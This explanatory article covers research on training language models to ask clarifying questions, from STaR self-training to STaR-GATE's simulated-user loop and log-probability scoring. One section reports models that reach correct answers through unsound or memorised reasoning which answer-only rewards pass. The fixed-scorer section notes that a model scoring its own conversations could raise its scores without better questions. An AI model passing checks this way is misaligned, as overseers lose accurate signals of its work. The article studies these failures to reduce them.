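# Training language models to ask better questions by practising on simulated users

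## What a request leaves unsaid, and when a question is worth asking

Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, write text in reply to requests in ordinary language. Most requests leave something out. For example, someone might ask for a pasta recipe without saying whether they eat meat. The assistant can ask, or it can guess and risk giving a vegetarian a recipe for bolognese.

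*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024), which also uses the pasta request as an example, calls this difficulty task ambiguity, meaning that the same words amount to different tasks depending on who typed them. A clarifying question is one an assistant asks a user to learn something the request left out. Language models rarely ask such questions, though waiters and doctors do so routinely, and a line of research tries to train models to ask them more often.

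Researchers usually fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, in this case conversations where a question helped. Paying real people to take part in many thousands of practice conversations would be too expensive, so researchers mostly use a simulated user, a second language model that plays the person who made the request. The main uncertainty in this field is how far simulated users can replace real people.

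Researchers also need a way to tell whether a question helped. One measure is log-probability, the logarithm of the probability a model gives to a text. The probability of a whole recipe is the product of the probabilities of its successive words, which is too small a number to work with, so researchers take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. Log-probabilities are negative, and values closer to zero mean a higher probability. If a good vegetarian recipe becomes more likely once the conversation contains "I don't eat meat", the question that prompted that reply helped. The other common measure is the win rate, the share of paired comparisons in which a judge (often another model) prefers one model's answer. A win rate of 50% means the judge favoured neither model overall.

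### What a question is worth

Questions cost the user time and patience, so the aim can't be simply to ask more. Decision theory prices a question by its value of information: how much better the expected outcome is if the assistant asks before acting. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, write it this way:

$$V(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{o \mid h,a}\left[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h,a,o]\right] - \max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h]$$

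Here *h* is the conversation so far, *a* the question, *o* the user's answer, *y* the assistant's eventual reply and *U(y)* what that reply is worth to the user. The first term is the value of the best reply the assistant could give after hearing the user's answer, averaged over the answers the user might give. The last term is the value of the best guess the assistant could make right now.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the person who wants pasta is vegetarian with probability 0.3. A meat recipe is worth 1 to a meat-eater and 0 to a vegetarian. A vegetarian recipe is worth 1 to a vegetarian and 0.6 to a meat-eater, who can eat it but would prefer meat.

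- Guessing meat is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70.
- Guessing vegetarian is worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72.
- Asking first, then serving whichever recipe fits, is worth 1.

The best guess is therefore the vegetarian dish, and the question is worth 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. Asking it is worthwhile if the burden on the user is less than 0.28.

The question's value of 0.28 depends on the assumptions. If only one user in twenty were vegetarian, guessing meat would be worth 0.95 and the question just 0.05. If meat-eaters were as happy with the vegetarian dish as with the meat one, the question would be worth nothing, however unsure the assistant was about the user's diet, because no answer could change what it should serve. The 0.28 also assumes that users answer truthfully, and if one in ten answers wrongly, the value drops to about 0.22.

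The value of a question therefore depends on how much its answer would change the reply, not on how uncertain the assistant is. Pranav M R and colleagues illustrate this with a request for a picture of a family at breakfast. An assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. The request leaves both open, but if the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the table matters more. They add that a question may help little by itself and still be worth asking because its answer makes a better second question possible. The formula leaves this out because it covers only one question ahead.

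These ideas predate language models. Pranav M R and colleagues trace them to Eric Horvitz's principles for software that shares the initiative with its user, which already called for the program to weigh the burden of a dialogue against its uncertainty about the user's goals. Rao and Daumé applied this to written clarifying questions in *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (2018). They collected 77,000 posts from three technical help forums on StackExchange, each paired with a clarifying question and its answer, and built a neural network that ranks questions by how useful the expected answer would be. On 500 posts that experts had judged, it clearly beat the baselines. But writing a question from scratch is harder than ranking candidates, and deciding whether to ask at all is harder still.

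### Why preference training discourages questions

A chat assistant gets most of its manners from preference training. Raters see two replies to the same message and mark the better one, and training then makes the preferred kind of reply more likely. In the pasta case, one reply is a decent recipe and the other is "Do you eat meat?" The recipe is worth something straight away. The question pays off only a turn later, in a better recipe that the rater never sees. A rater who scores single replies honestly will tend to pick the recipe. (Some newer methods simulate the later turns before scoring.)

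The evidence that this happens is less direct than citations of it sometimes suggest. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, took human conversations from emotional support, language teaching and charity persuasion, and had models write the supporter's, teacher's or persuader's next turn. They counted clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements. In the support conversations, people asked follow-up questions in 28% of turns and GPT-3.5 in 11%. People asked for clarification in 3% of turns and GPT-3.5 in none.

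To find the cause, they trained an open model, Mistral 7B, in two stages and tested ten saved versions from each. The first stage, ordinary fine-tuning on example dialogues, made no measurable difference. During the second, preference training, the model agreed less with people about when to ask a follow-up as training went on (a correlation of −0.70 with the amount of training), and less about when to ask for clarification (−0.78). Follow-ups dropped from 20% to 16% of turns between the two stages, but clarifications, which were rare throughout, rose from 0.5% to 0.9%. In a separate set of models whose preference data came from human raters, questions and acknowledgements also became less frequent on average.

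In UltraFeedback, the preference dataset that Shaikh and colleagues used for Mistral, preferred replies contained a question less often than rejected ones (13.8% against 18.4%). The ratings are synthetic, so this difference describes the model's training data rather than what people like. Mistral is also a small model from 2023, and commercial laboratories don't publish their preference data, so we can't check whether theirs shows the same pattern.

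### How often current models ask

Later studies of stronger models mostly find that they also rarely ask clarifying questions. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as "Who was the president?" with no year. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models flagged 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. But if they were given only the question, they typically answered it more than 95% of the time, and the highest rate of clarifying questions was about 5%. The gap between recognising ambiguity and acting on it is real but probably smaller than these figures suggest, because many of the models also flagged plenty of clear questions as ambiguous. The models tested, which include GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, are also old by now.

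In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, the newest system in this group of studies, and two smaller open systems as "deep research agents", which search the web at length and write reports with citations. They removed details from well-formed research questions. When every important detail was missing, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13–18% of cases, depending on the question set, and the other two systems asked in 2% or fewer. When only the scope was missing (the period, the place, the patient group), GPT-5.4 almost never asked, yet its score on one question set fell from 0.61 to 0.47.

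One of the study's examples concerns nebulised tranexamic acid, a drug that slows bleeding, for patients who bleed after a tonsillectomy. When the request left out the tonsillectomy, one of the smaller agents wrote mostly about people coughing up blood from the lungs, and its score halved. Overall, citations supported the text about as well when requests were missing details as when they were complete, so a reader may not notice that a properly sourced report answers a different question.

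The ideal for these rates is not 100%. In another of Wen and colleagues' examples, deleting "moderate-to-severe" from a question about eczema treatment did no harm, because the answer covered severe cases anyway. Asking the user about severity would therefore have had no value.

A wrong guess does more harm when a coding agent makes it, because the agent acts on it for dozens of steps. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) shortened 500 real bug reports until key facts were missing and gave the full versions to a simulated user. Without an explicit instruction to interact, the agents almost never asked questions, even when the report was badly incomplete. When the researchers required interaction, every model fixed significantly more bugs, with improvements of up to 74% over working alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its performance on the full reports. The gains may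 be smaller with real users, because the simulated user answers reliably whenever the full report contains the fact, and the researchers suspect that it is more cooperative than real people would be.

When a task requires models to ask questions, they often ask poor ones. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) simulates a travel-planning customer who starts vague and reveals preferences only indirectly. Claude 4 Sonnet was the best at uncovering preferences, but its questions brought out only 26% of them in the main test, and only about a quarter of its messages to the customer touched on a real preference. More recent models still ask for too much or too little. In *LHAW* (2026), a test of long tasks with details removed, a judge model found that GPT-5.2 asked for more than it needed in 38% of the runs where it asked anything, while Google's Gemini models asked for too little in 31%.

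The only contrary evidence comes from deployment. Anthropic reports that its coding agent, Claude Code, stops to ask questions on complex tasks more often than people interrupt it, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. So at least one widely used agent does ask unprompted. But people rarely interrupt it, so it could ask more often than they interrupt and still ask few questions. The comparison also doesn't show how many questions it should have asked but didn't.

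### Prompting a model to ask

The simple remedy is to tell the model to ask. *CLAM*, an early framework, prompted a model to judge whether a question was ambiguous, write a clarifying question if so, and answer after the reply. In tests with simulated users, this improved accuracy on a mix of clear and ambiguous questions. The best-known test with real people is GATE (generative active task elicitation), from *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023).

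The GATE study gave each of its 388 participants five minutes to convey their preferences in one of three domains: which online articles they would want to read; when, if ever, it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread; or which email addresses software should accept as valid. People turned out to differ even about email addresses. In the GATE conditions, GPT-4 asked the questions, and each group got one kind: invented examples to judge, yes-or-no questions, or open-ended questions. For comparison, other participants wrote a short paragraph describing their preferences. In the article domain only, two further groups labelled articles from a fixed pool, with one group's articles drawn at random and the other's chosen for variety.

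Afterwards each participant judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 predicted those judgements from only the transcript, the paragraph or the labels. The score compared the probability GPT-4 gave to the participant's actual answer with the probability it gave before any interaction.

Questioning beat the self-written paragraph in six of ten comparisons on the final score, and in seven of ten when the score also credited speed. Yes-or-no questions did better than the paragraph in every domain, though in the bread domain the sample was too small to rule out chance. In the article domain, questioning also did significantly better than labelling from the pool, and open-ended questions did particularly well. Participants generally found answering questions less mentally demanding than writing the paragraph. In the email domain, the paragraphs made predictions slightly worse than having no information.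 This may have been chance, but some people did describe themselves inaccurately. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk and later accepted an address ending in .edu.

That is a respectable but not overwhelming result for a method that needed only a prompt and five minutes. It shows only that questions help when someone has already decided that the model should ask them. Every GATE participant had set aside the time, so the model never had to decide whether a question was worth the interruption.

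Prompting works badly when the model has to decide when to ask. Shaikh and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 to clarify when necessary and to follow up. Its rate of follow-up questions in the support conversations rose from 11% to 42%, which was 1.5 times the human supporters' rate, but it still agreed poorly with people about when to ask. For clarifying questions, the agreement was slightly worse than chance.

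Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested their coding agents with three strengths of instruction on a mix of complete and incomplete bug reports. In each cell below, the first number is the share of incomplete reports on which the agent failed to ask a question, and the second is the share of complete reports on which it asked one needlessly.

| Model | "You may ask" | "Check you have everything" | "Asking is critical" |
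|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% / 8% | 42% / 10% | 18% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% / 0% | 9% / 24% | 10% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% / 0% | 90% / 2% | 66% / 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 31% / 30% | 83% / 8% | 94% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% / 46% | 9% / 95% | 6% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

A prompt that works for one model can be useless or harmful for another. Claude Sonnet 4 responds roughly as one would hope when a prompt encourages it to ask questions. Llama asks about nearly everything when firmly encouraged, Deepseek asks less the more firmly it is encouraged, and Qwen, though a strong coder, never asks.

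Requiring a fixed number of questions doesn't solve the problem either. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a study of agents that turn plain requests into database queries, an agent told to ask ten questions asked on average 4.8 that addressed a real ambiguity, 2.9 about things that didn't matter and 1.8 that the user couldn't answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that on software tasks, performance often levels off or declines as the agent asks more questions, while the burden on the user keeps growing.

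A prompt can describe good questions in general terms, but it doesn't update the model's weights based on whether a question improved the answer or wasted the user's time. Andukuri and colleagues similarly object that prompted questions are often irrelevant to the task, so they fine-tune the model on conversations whose questions turned out to help.

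## STaR: a model trained on its own successful reasoning

Andukuri and colleagues took their training loop from work on teaching models to reason. Language models do better on arithmetic and word problems when they write out intermediate steps, called a rationale, before answering. Hiring people to write thousands of rationales is expensive, and showing the model only a few usually works worse than fine-tuning it on a large set of answers without rationales. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) proposed in *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner) that the model write its own rationales and train on those that reach the correct answer.

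### The loop, step by step

The method needs a pretrained model, a large set of problems with known answers, and about ten example problems with rationales. Each round goes as follows.

1. The model reads the worked examples followed by a new problem, and writes a rationale and an answer. It does this once for every problem.
2. A program compares each answer with the answer key and throws out the attempts that got it wrong. Nobody checks the rationales.
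3. The model tries the failed problems again, this time with the correct answer marked in the prompt. If the new rationale ends in that answer, the program keeps it and deletes the hint, so the training example looks as if the model had solved the problem unaided. Zelikman and colleagues call this step rationalization.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original model on everything the program kept.

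The fine-tuned model writes the rationales for the next round, and the researchers stop when accuracy levels off. Training restarts from the original model each time, which reduces overfitting, so improvements carry over between rounds only through the better training set that the improved model writes.

One question in the experiments asks how a dog is likely to communicate with another dog. The options are "reproduce", "bark", "do many things", "clone" and "jump up". In the first round, the untrained model got this wrong. Given the hint "CORRECT" beside "bark", it wrote that the answer must be a way for a dog to communicate with another dog, that dogs bark to communicate with each other, and that the answer is therefore "bark". The program then deleted the hint and added the example to the training set.

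In the second round, the fine-tuned model sees the question again without the hint. If it now answers "bark", its new rationale replaces the old one in the training set. If it fails, it gets the hint again. The paper doesn't follow the dog question any further, but it prints other questions that the model failed at first and later solved. In one, someone puts a towel in a cardboard box for a kitten, and the trained model reasons that a kitten would be comfortable in a warm place.

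### Expert iteration and the policy gradient

STaR is a form of expert iteration, a training method that Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) developed for the board game Hex in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. Their program combined a neural network, called the apprentice, that chose moves almost instantly with a slower tree search, called the expert, that simulated 10,000 games from the current position to choose a move. In each round, the apprentice played against itself to produce positions, the expert searched each position for a good move, and the researchers trained a new apprentice to imitate the expert. The new apprentice then steered the next search towards promising moves, which improved the expert too.

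This feedback made the search much stronger. A search guided by a trained network won 97% of its games against the same search without one, while a search with twice as many simulations won only 56%. The finished program also beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion, in 75% of games when both ran 10,000 iterations per move. AlphaGo Zero, which learned to play Go without human games, uses an independently developed version of the method.

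In STaR, the apprentice is the language model, and an answer key replaces tree search as the expert. The key can fill this role because the attempts that match it are better on average than the model's attempts as a whole. It is a weaker expert than the Hex search because it can only select from what the model has already written, while the search could find good moves that the network would never have chosen.

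Zelikman and colleagues also read the loop as an approximation to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives a reward. Here the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the aim is to maximise the expected number of problems solved:

$$J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{\hat r_i, \hat y_i \sim p(\cdot \mid x_i)}\left[\mathbb{1}(\hat y_i = y_i)\right]$$

In this formula *xᵢ* is a problem, *yᵢ* its correct answer, and *r̂ᵢ* and *ŷᵢ* the rationale and answer that the model writes. The symbol 𝟙 stands for the reward. To increase *J*, we need its gradient, the direction in which to change the model's weights. The expectation is a sum over all possible attempts of probability times reward, and the gradient of a probability *p* equals *p* times the gradient of log *p*. That gives

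$$\nabla J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{\hat r_i, \hat y_i \sim p(\cdot \mid x_i)}\left[\mathbb{1}(\hat y_i = y_i)\, \nabla \log p(\hat r_i, \hat y_i \mid x_i)\right]$$

The last factor is the change that makes an attempt more likely, and fine-tuning on that attempt makes the same change. Wrong attempts have a reward of 0, so they drop out of the sum. Following this gradient, called the policy gradient, therefore amounts to fine-tuning on only the correct attempts.

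STaR takes two shortcuts. It uses only the model's most likely attempt at each problem instead of a random sample, which reduces noise but also makes the attempts less varied. It also takes many training steps on one batch of attempts, although under the formula each change to the weights requires fresh attempts. Rationalization fits the formula less well, since the model is given the answer before it generates the hinted rationales.

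Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, give a related account that makes it easier to see what a single round does. In their version, the ideal new model produces each attempt with a probability proportional to its old probability times its reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's attempts at the dog question divide like this:

| Attempt | Probability before | Reward | Probability after |
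|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning, "bark" | 0.2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Circular reasoning, "bark" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Any other answer | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy rises from 30% to 100%, but a third of the correct answers come from circular reasoning both before and after training. Sound and circular reasoning get the same reward when the answer is correct. Across many problems, sound reasoning should still become more common because it reaches the correct answer more often, and STaR relies on this. The table also shows that when the model never solves a problem, every attempt has a reward of 0, so there is nothing to train on.

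### What the experiments found in 2022

Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on three kinds of problem. The simplest was adding two numbers of up to five digits, with the working written out column by column. Before training, GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right. After one round with rationalization it got 32% of them right, and after 16 rounds its accuracy over all lengths was 89.5%. A GPT-J trained on 10,000 sums without any working reached 76.3%. Rationalization also let the model learn several lengths at once instead of more or less in order.

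The other two tests were CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, such as the one about the dog, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that take two to eight steps to solve.

| Model and training | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, worked examples in the prompt only | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned on answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| GPT-J, STaR without rationalization | 68.8% | 10.1% |
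| GPT-J, STaR with rationalization | 72.5% | 10.7% |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned on answers alone | 73.0% | not reported |

The paper's best-known result is the near-tie on CommonsenseQA between GPT-J trained with STaR and GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger. It compares a small model that reasons with a large one that answers directly, so it doesn't show how GPT-3 would have done if trained with STaR. The researchers also ran STaR until accuracy stopped rising and reported the best score, which may slightly overstate STaR's accuracy.

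The gain also depended on keeping the worked examples in the prompt during fine-tuning, as in the runs behind the figures above. When they were left out, STaR without rationalization scored 60.9%, barely better than training on answers alone, while STaR with rationalization still scored 69.9%.

To see whether the reasoning itself had improved, the researchers asked 20 crowdworkers to rank rationales for questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after training. The crowdworkers were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's rationale above the untrained model's. They were also 74% more likely to prefer it to a human-written one, but this is weak evidence that its reasoning was good, because the human rationales came from a carelessly written dataset in which "Rivers flow trough valleys" appears more than 400 times.

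STaR's scores are long out of date. Two years later, in *B-STAR*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran the same type of loop on Mistral 7B, which is only slightly larger than GPT-J, and the model scored 40.5% on GSM8K. They had first fine-tuned it on worked solutions, so the two runs aren't directly comparable, but most of the difference probably comes from the better starting model.

### Correct answers from bad reasoning

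The filter checks only the final answer, so it can pass a rationale whose reasoning doesn't support that answer. One CommonsenseQA question describes a squirrel running up to its home and asks what a small dog is likely to be barking up. The model wrote that the answer must be a place where a small dog would bark, that squirrels are not small dogs, and that the answer is therefore "tree". The rationale passed because "tree" is correct.

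How often flawed reasoning reaches a correct answer depends on the task. In column addition, a mistake in the working nearly always produces a wrong total, so the answer is a good test of the working. On a five-way multiple-choice question, a random guess has a 20% chance of being right, and simple word association raises that to about 30%. On yes-or-no questions, a random guess is right half the time, and Zelikman and colleagues describe such tasks as an open problem for the method.

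Harder problems make the filter less reliable too. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) reports a hand check of a 62-billion-parameter model's correct answers on MATH, a set of competition problems. An estimated 8% of the correct answers had faulty reasoning overall, and 30% did at the hardest level.

Two ways to collect more successes are to sample more randomly and to use rationalization, where the model is given the correct answer as a hint. Both risk letting in more bad reasoning, and the evidence on which is worse conflicts. Zelikman and colleagues sampled more randomly to get more correct answers, but many of these had incorrect reasoning, and the resulting models were worse than those trained without either random sampling or hints. Singh and colleagues, working with Google's larger PaLM 2 models, sampled randomly with good results. They dropped rationalization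 because in preliminary experiments it led to many more correct answers with incorrect reasoning. A stronger model may need less help to find sound solutions. In any case, a hint lets the model work backwards from the answer, and writing a plausible justification is easier than solving the problem.

Models trained since STaR still have this problem. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for the final answer only. Given 1,024 attempts at each problem from a 2024 mathematics competition, the model found the correct answer at least once on about 58% of them, but by sound reasoning on only 26.7%. The researchers use the term "miracle step" for a correct result that appears suddenly after a failed derivation. They suspect that the model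 has often memorised the answer. When they made it answer without reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for problems with other kinds of unsound solution.

Larger models make the same mistakes. On 32 questions, GPT-5 got 29 correct answers, 4 of them by unsound reasoning, and OpenAI's o4-mini got 25, 12 of them by unsound reasoning. Mang and colleagues picked these questions because the small Qwen model had only ever solved them by unsound reasoning, so the rates on ordinary questions are probably lower. To reduce these mistakes, they had a second model grade each whole solution against a marking scheme written for that problem. Training on those grades cut miracle steps by 71% and raised the share of competition problems solved soundly from 26.7% to 62.6%. However, a person or a model has to write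 a marking scheme for every problem, which gives up much of STaR's simplicity.

### Problems that stay unsolved, and solutions that grow alike

Rationalization was meant to produce training examples from problems the model couldn't solve. On CommonsenseQA, it raised the share of training questions that contributed an example from 69.7% to 86.7%. On GSM8K, however, hinted rationales made up only 0.5% of the training set, and more than 70% of the training problems still contributed no example. Being told the final number apparently doesn't help a small model much in finding the steps that lead to it.

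The loop also tends to run out of new solutions to train on. Singh and colleagues saw little further improvement after a couple of rounds, and Zeng and colleagues investigated why. They ran nine rounds on MATH with Mistral 7B, drawing 32 solutions per problem each time. (Their loop continued training the latest model instead of restarting from the original, so it isn't quite STaR.) They measured variety as the proportion of distinct equations among the correct solutions. When they filtered solutions only by their final answer, this proportion fell sharply over the rounds. The chance of finding a correct solution among 32 attempts rose at first, then fell back almost to the level of a model that had never been through the loop.

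Their main comparison, on 500 test problems, includes a version that restarts from the original model, as STaR does:

| Training on MATH | Correct on one attempt | At least one correct in 32 | At least four different correct solutions in 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions only | 17.0% | 60.8% | 31.2% |
| Loop, restarting each round | 22.8% | 60.0% | 33.6% |
| Loop, training continuously | 23.0% | 57.2% | 38.2% |

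Both loops made the model more reliable on a single attempt, but neither increased the number of problems it could solve within 32 attempts. This suggests that the loop mostly makes a model more consistent on problems it could already solve occasionally. The pattern is weaker on GSM8K, where the share solved within 32 attempts barely changed, and on programming problems, where it rose slightly.

Zeng and colleagues' own method, B-STaR, adjusts the sampling as training goes on. Before each round it tries several settings on a few hundred training problems and picks the one with the highest average "balance score", which for a single problem is

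$$\min\left(\frac{n'}{n^*}, 1\right) \cdot \frac{n'}{n}$$

where *n* is the number of solutions the filter keeps, *n′* the number of those that are correct and different from each other, and *n\** the number wanted. If the target is six and the filter keeps four solutions, three of them correct and distinct, the score is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. In practice the method sampled cautiously at first and more randomly later, once the model was accurate enough for variety to become the bottleneck. It reached 27.8% on MATH, against 23.2% for the continuous loop with the same reward model and fixed settings.

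### What the starting model must already do

STaR failed with GPT-2, a smaller and older model, which couldn't get started even on arithmetic. A model needs more than basic competence, though. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) trained two models of the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game where the player combines given numbers to hit a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after identical reinforcement learning Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

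The researchers looked for four habits in the models' reasoning: checking intermediate results, abandoning an approach that isn't working, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before any training. To test whether the habits caused the difference in improvement, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on a small set of solutions that displayed them, then trained it with standard reinforcement learning. It improved about as much as Qwen had. Solutions with the right habits but wrong answers worked just as well, while placeholder text of the same length had no effect. This is good evidence that the habits caused the improvement, though it comes from small models and mostly from one game. The explanation also applies to STaR, because both training methods can only strengthen behaviour that already appears in successful attempts.

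The same condition applies to a model learning to ask questions. If it never asks any, the filter has no good questions to keep. Qwen 3 Coder, for example, never asked a question under any of the instructions that Vijayvargiya and colleagues tried. A prompt that makes the model ask can solve this problem, much as the worked examples got GPT-J to write rationales.

STaR's answer key is harder to replace. STaR can judge tens of thousands of attempts because each check only compares two short answers. A question like "Do you eat meat?" has no answer key, because its value depends on the user and shows only in the later recipe. There is also no single correct question to offer as a hint when the model fails. STaR-GATE therefore scores the whole conversation by how likely a good answer for that user is, given what was said.

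## STaR-GATE: how the questioning loop works

STaR-GATE, which Andukuri and colleagues presented at the 2024 Conference on Language Modeling, uses three language models. The Questioner, the model being trained, receives a request, asks the user a few questions and then answers. The Roleplayer simulates the user and replies to the questions. The Oracle stays outside the conversation and writes a reference answer for that user. The researchers call this the gold response and use it to score the conversations.

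The Questioner, the Roleplayer and the Oracle differ mainly in the information they receive. Each simulated user is based on a persona, a short description of an invented person. The Roleplayer and the Oracle receive the persona, while the Questioner receives only the person's name and has to find out the rest by asking.

| Role | Model | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioner | Mistral 7B Instruct | Request, user's name, conversation | Questions, then the answer |
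| Roleplayer | Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | Request, persona, conversation | The user's replies |
| Oracle | GPT-4 | Request, persona | The gold response |

STaR-GATE prompts the Questioner to write one open-ended question of at most three sentences. It forbids the Questioner to answer the request at this stage and threatens it with a $2,000 charge if it does. The Questioner must always ask something, so it decides only what to ask. The Roleplayer has to speak in the first person, keep its replies under three sentences and never solve the request itself.

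### Requests, personas and gold responses

The requests come from an open dataset of assistant conversations. Andukuri and colleagues took the first 550 conversations and kept only the human's message from each. These messages are everyday questions, such as which wine goes with steak, how to prepare for a job interview and how to reach a member of Congress.

GPT-4 wrote 110 personas. For each one, the researchers showed it two examples from an existing collection and asked for someone who could be a character in a story with a complex plot. One persona, June, owns a struggling bistro in Brooklyn and has a tortoiseshell cat named Monet. Another, Zara, is an astrophysicist at a research station in the Andes who grew up sailing in Croatia and now exchanges enigmatic letters with a stranger who sent her a message in a bottle.

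The researchers divided the requests and personas into three groups and paired every request with every persona in its group:

| Group | Requests | Personas | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training A | 250 | 50 | 12,500 |
| Training B | 250 | 50 | 12,500 |
| Test | 50 | 10 | 500 |
| Total | 550 | 110 | 25,500 |

The Oracle wrote a gold response for each pair of request and persona, which makes 25,500 triples. Both the requests and the personas in the test group are new to the Questioner. Each request comes from many personas, so the Questioner can't learn a single good answer to it.

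The Oracle writes a gold response of at most ten sentences after reading only the persona and the request, with no conversation. It is instructed to use the person's background only where it is useful. When Zara asks how to prepare for a job interview, the gold response suggests that she review her latest research and check her internet connection, because an interview from the Andes will probably be by video. It also compares unexpected interview questions to her enigmatic letters and recommends finding a routine that calms her the way sailing does.

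The peculiarities of these answers determine which questions count as good. A conversation that brings up sailing and the letters should make Zara's gold response more likely, although neither has much to do with a job interview. Asking which job she is applying for would be more useful to a real person, but Zara's persona doesn't mention an interview. In one printed conversation, the Roleplayer makes up a job leading a team at a private institution with advanced telescopes. The Oracle wrote its answer without these details, so they can do little to make that answer more likely. The score therefore measures how well a conversation recovers the persona, which only roughly matches how well it would help someone.

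### Scoring a conversation

The aim of training is to maximise

$$J = \sum_i \sum_j \mathbb{E}_{s_{ij}}\left[\log p_{Q_{\text{BASE}}}(g_{ij} \mid t_i, s_{ij})\right]$$

Here *tᵢ* is a request, *gᵢⱼ* is the gold response to it for persona *j*, and *sᵢⱼ* is a conversation between the Questioner and the Roleplayer. *Q*<sub>BASE</sub> is the Mistral model before any training on questions. The formula sums, over all pairs of request and persona, the average log-probability that *Q*<sub>BASE</sub> assigns to the gold response given the request and the conversation.

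We can also express the score as a gain over having no conversation:

$$\log p_{Q_{\text{BASE}}}(g \mid t, s) - \log p_{Q_{\text{BASE}}}(g \mid t)$$

The second term is the same for every conversation about a given pair, so the conversation with the highest score also has the largest gain. This gain resembles the value of information, but it uses the log-probability of one good answer in place of the reply's value to the user. The formula has no term for the user's time, so any question that raises the log-probability counts as progress, however small the increase.

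Scoring takes little compute because the original model only has to process the gold response once, without writing an answer of its own. That single pass gives the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) given everything before it. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, point out the same advantage for models that learn to reason.

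As an example with invented numbers, suppose a vegetarian asks for a pasta recipe and the gold response is 200 tokens long. Three conversations, each with a single question, score as follows:

| The Questioner asks about | Log-probability of the gold response | Per token |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking time | −310 | −1.550 |
| Foods the user avoids | −285 | −1.425 |
| Favourite sauces | −298 | −1.490 |

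The researchers would keep the conversation about foods the user avoids. The gold response's log-probability is 25 higher after that conversation than after the one about cooking time, which makes the response as a whole *e*²⁵, or about 72 billion, times more likely. The difference per token is only 0.125, so each token is on average about 13% more likely.

The lead is probably concentrated in a few words. Words like "the" and "minutes" are about as likely whatever the user eats, but the probability of "lentils" might rise from 1% to 50% once the user has said they're vegetarian. That change adds 3.9 to the score, so six or seven such words would account for the whole lead.

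Dividing by length doesn't change which of a pair's conversations scores highest, because the researchers score them all against the same 200 tokens. As Kwiatkowski and colleagues note, it only changes how much different answers count relative to one another, and STaR-GATE never ranks conversations about different pairs against each other.

The logarithm doesn't affect the choice either, since the larger of two probabilities also has the larger logarithm. It does matter in methods that use the size of the reward. A log-probability of −285 corresponds to a probability of about 10⁻¹²⁴, which is effectively zero as a reward. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained models to reason towards long answers, those rewarded with plain probabilities made no progress, while those rewarded with log-probabilities did about as well as models fine-tuned directly on the answers.

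### Why the scorer stays fixed

The original model scores the conversations in every round, even after the Questioner has changed. Because the scorer is fixed, a higher score on the same pair can come only from a different conversation. If the current Questioner scored its own conversations, by the second round it would have practised writing personalised answers, so it might give the gold response a higher probability whatever the user had said. Scores would then rise without any improvement in the questions.

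Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, tested this choice between a fixed scorer and the model in training. Their method, CIGAsk, also scores questions by the log-probability of a known answer. They used it to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions about financial tables, where some of the questions left out a detail such as the year. With a fixed scorer, the model's answers scored 0.795 for word overlap with the correct ones, and the model asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous questions. When the model in training did the scoring, those figures were only 0.607 and 23%.

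This comparison uses one training run per version, but the difference is large. STaR-GATE may benefit less from a fixed scorer because it uses scores only to rank ten conversations at a time, while CIGAsk uses the size of each score in hundreds of small updates.

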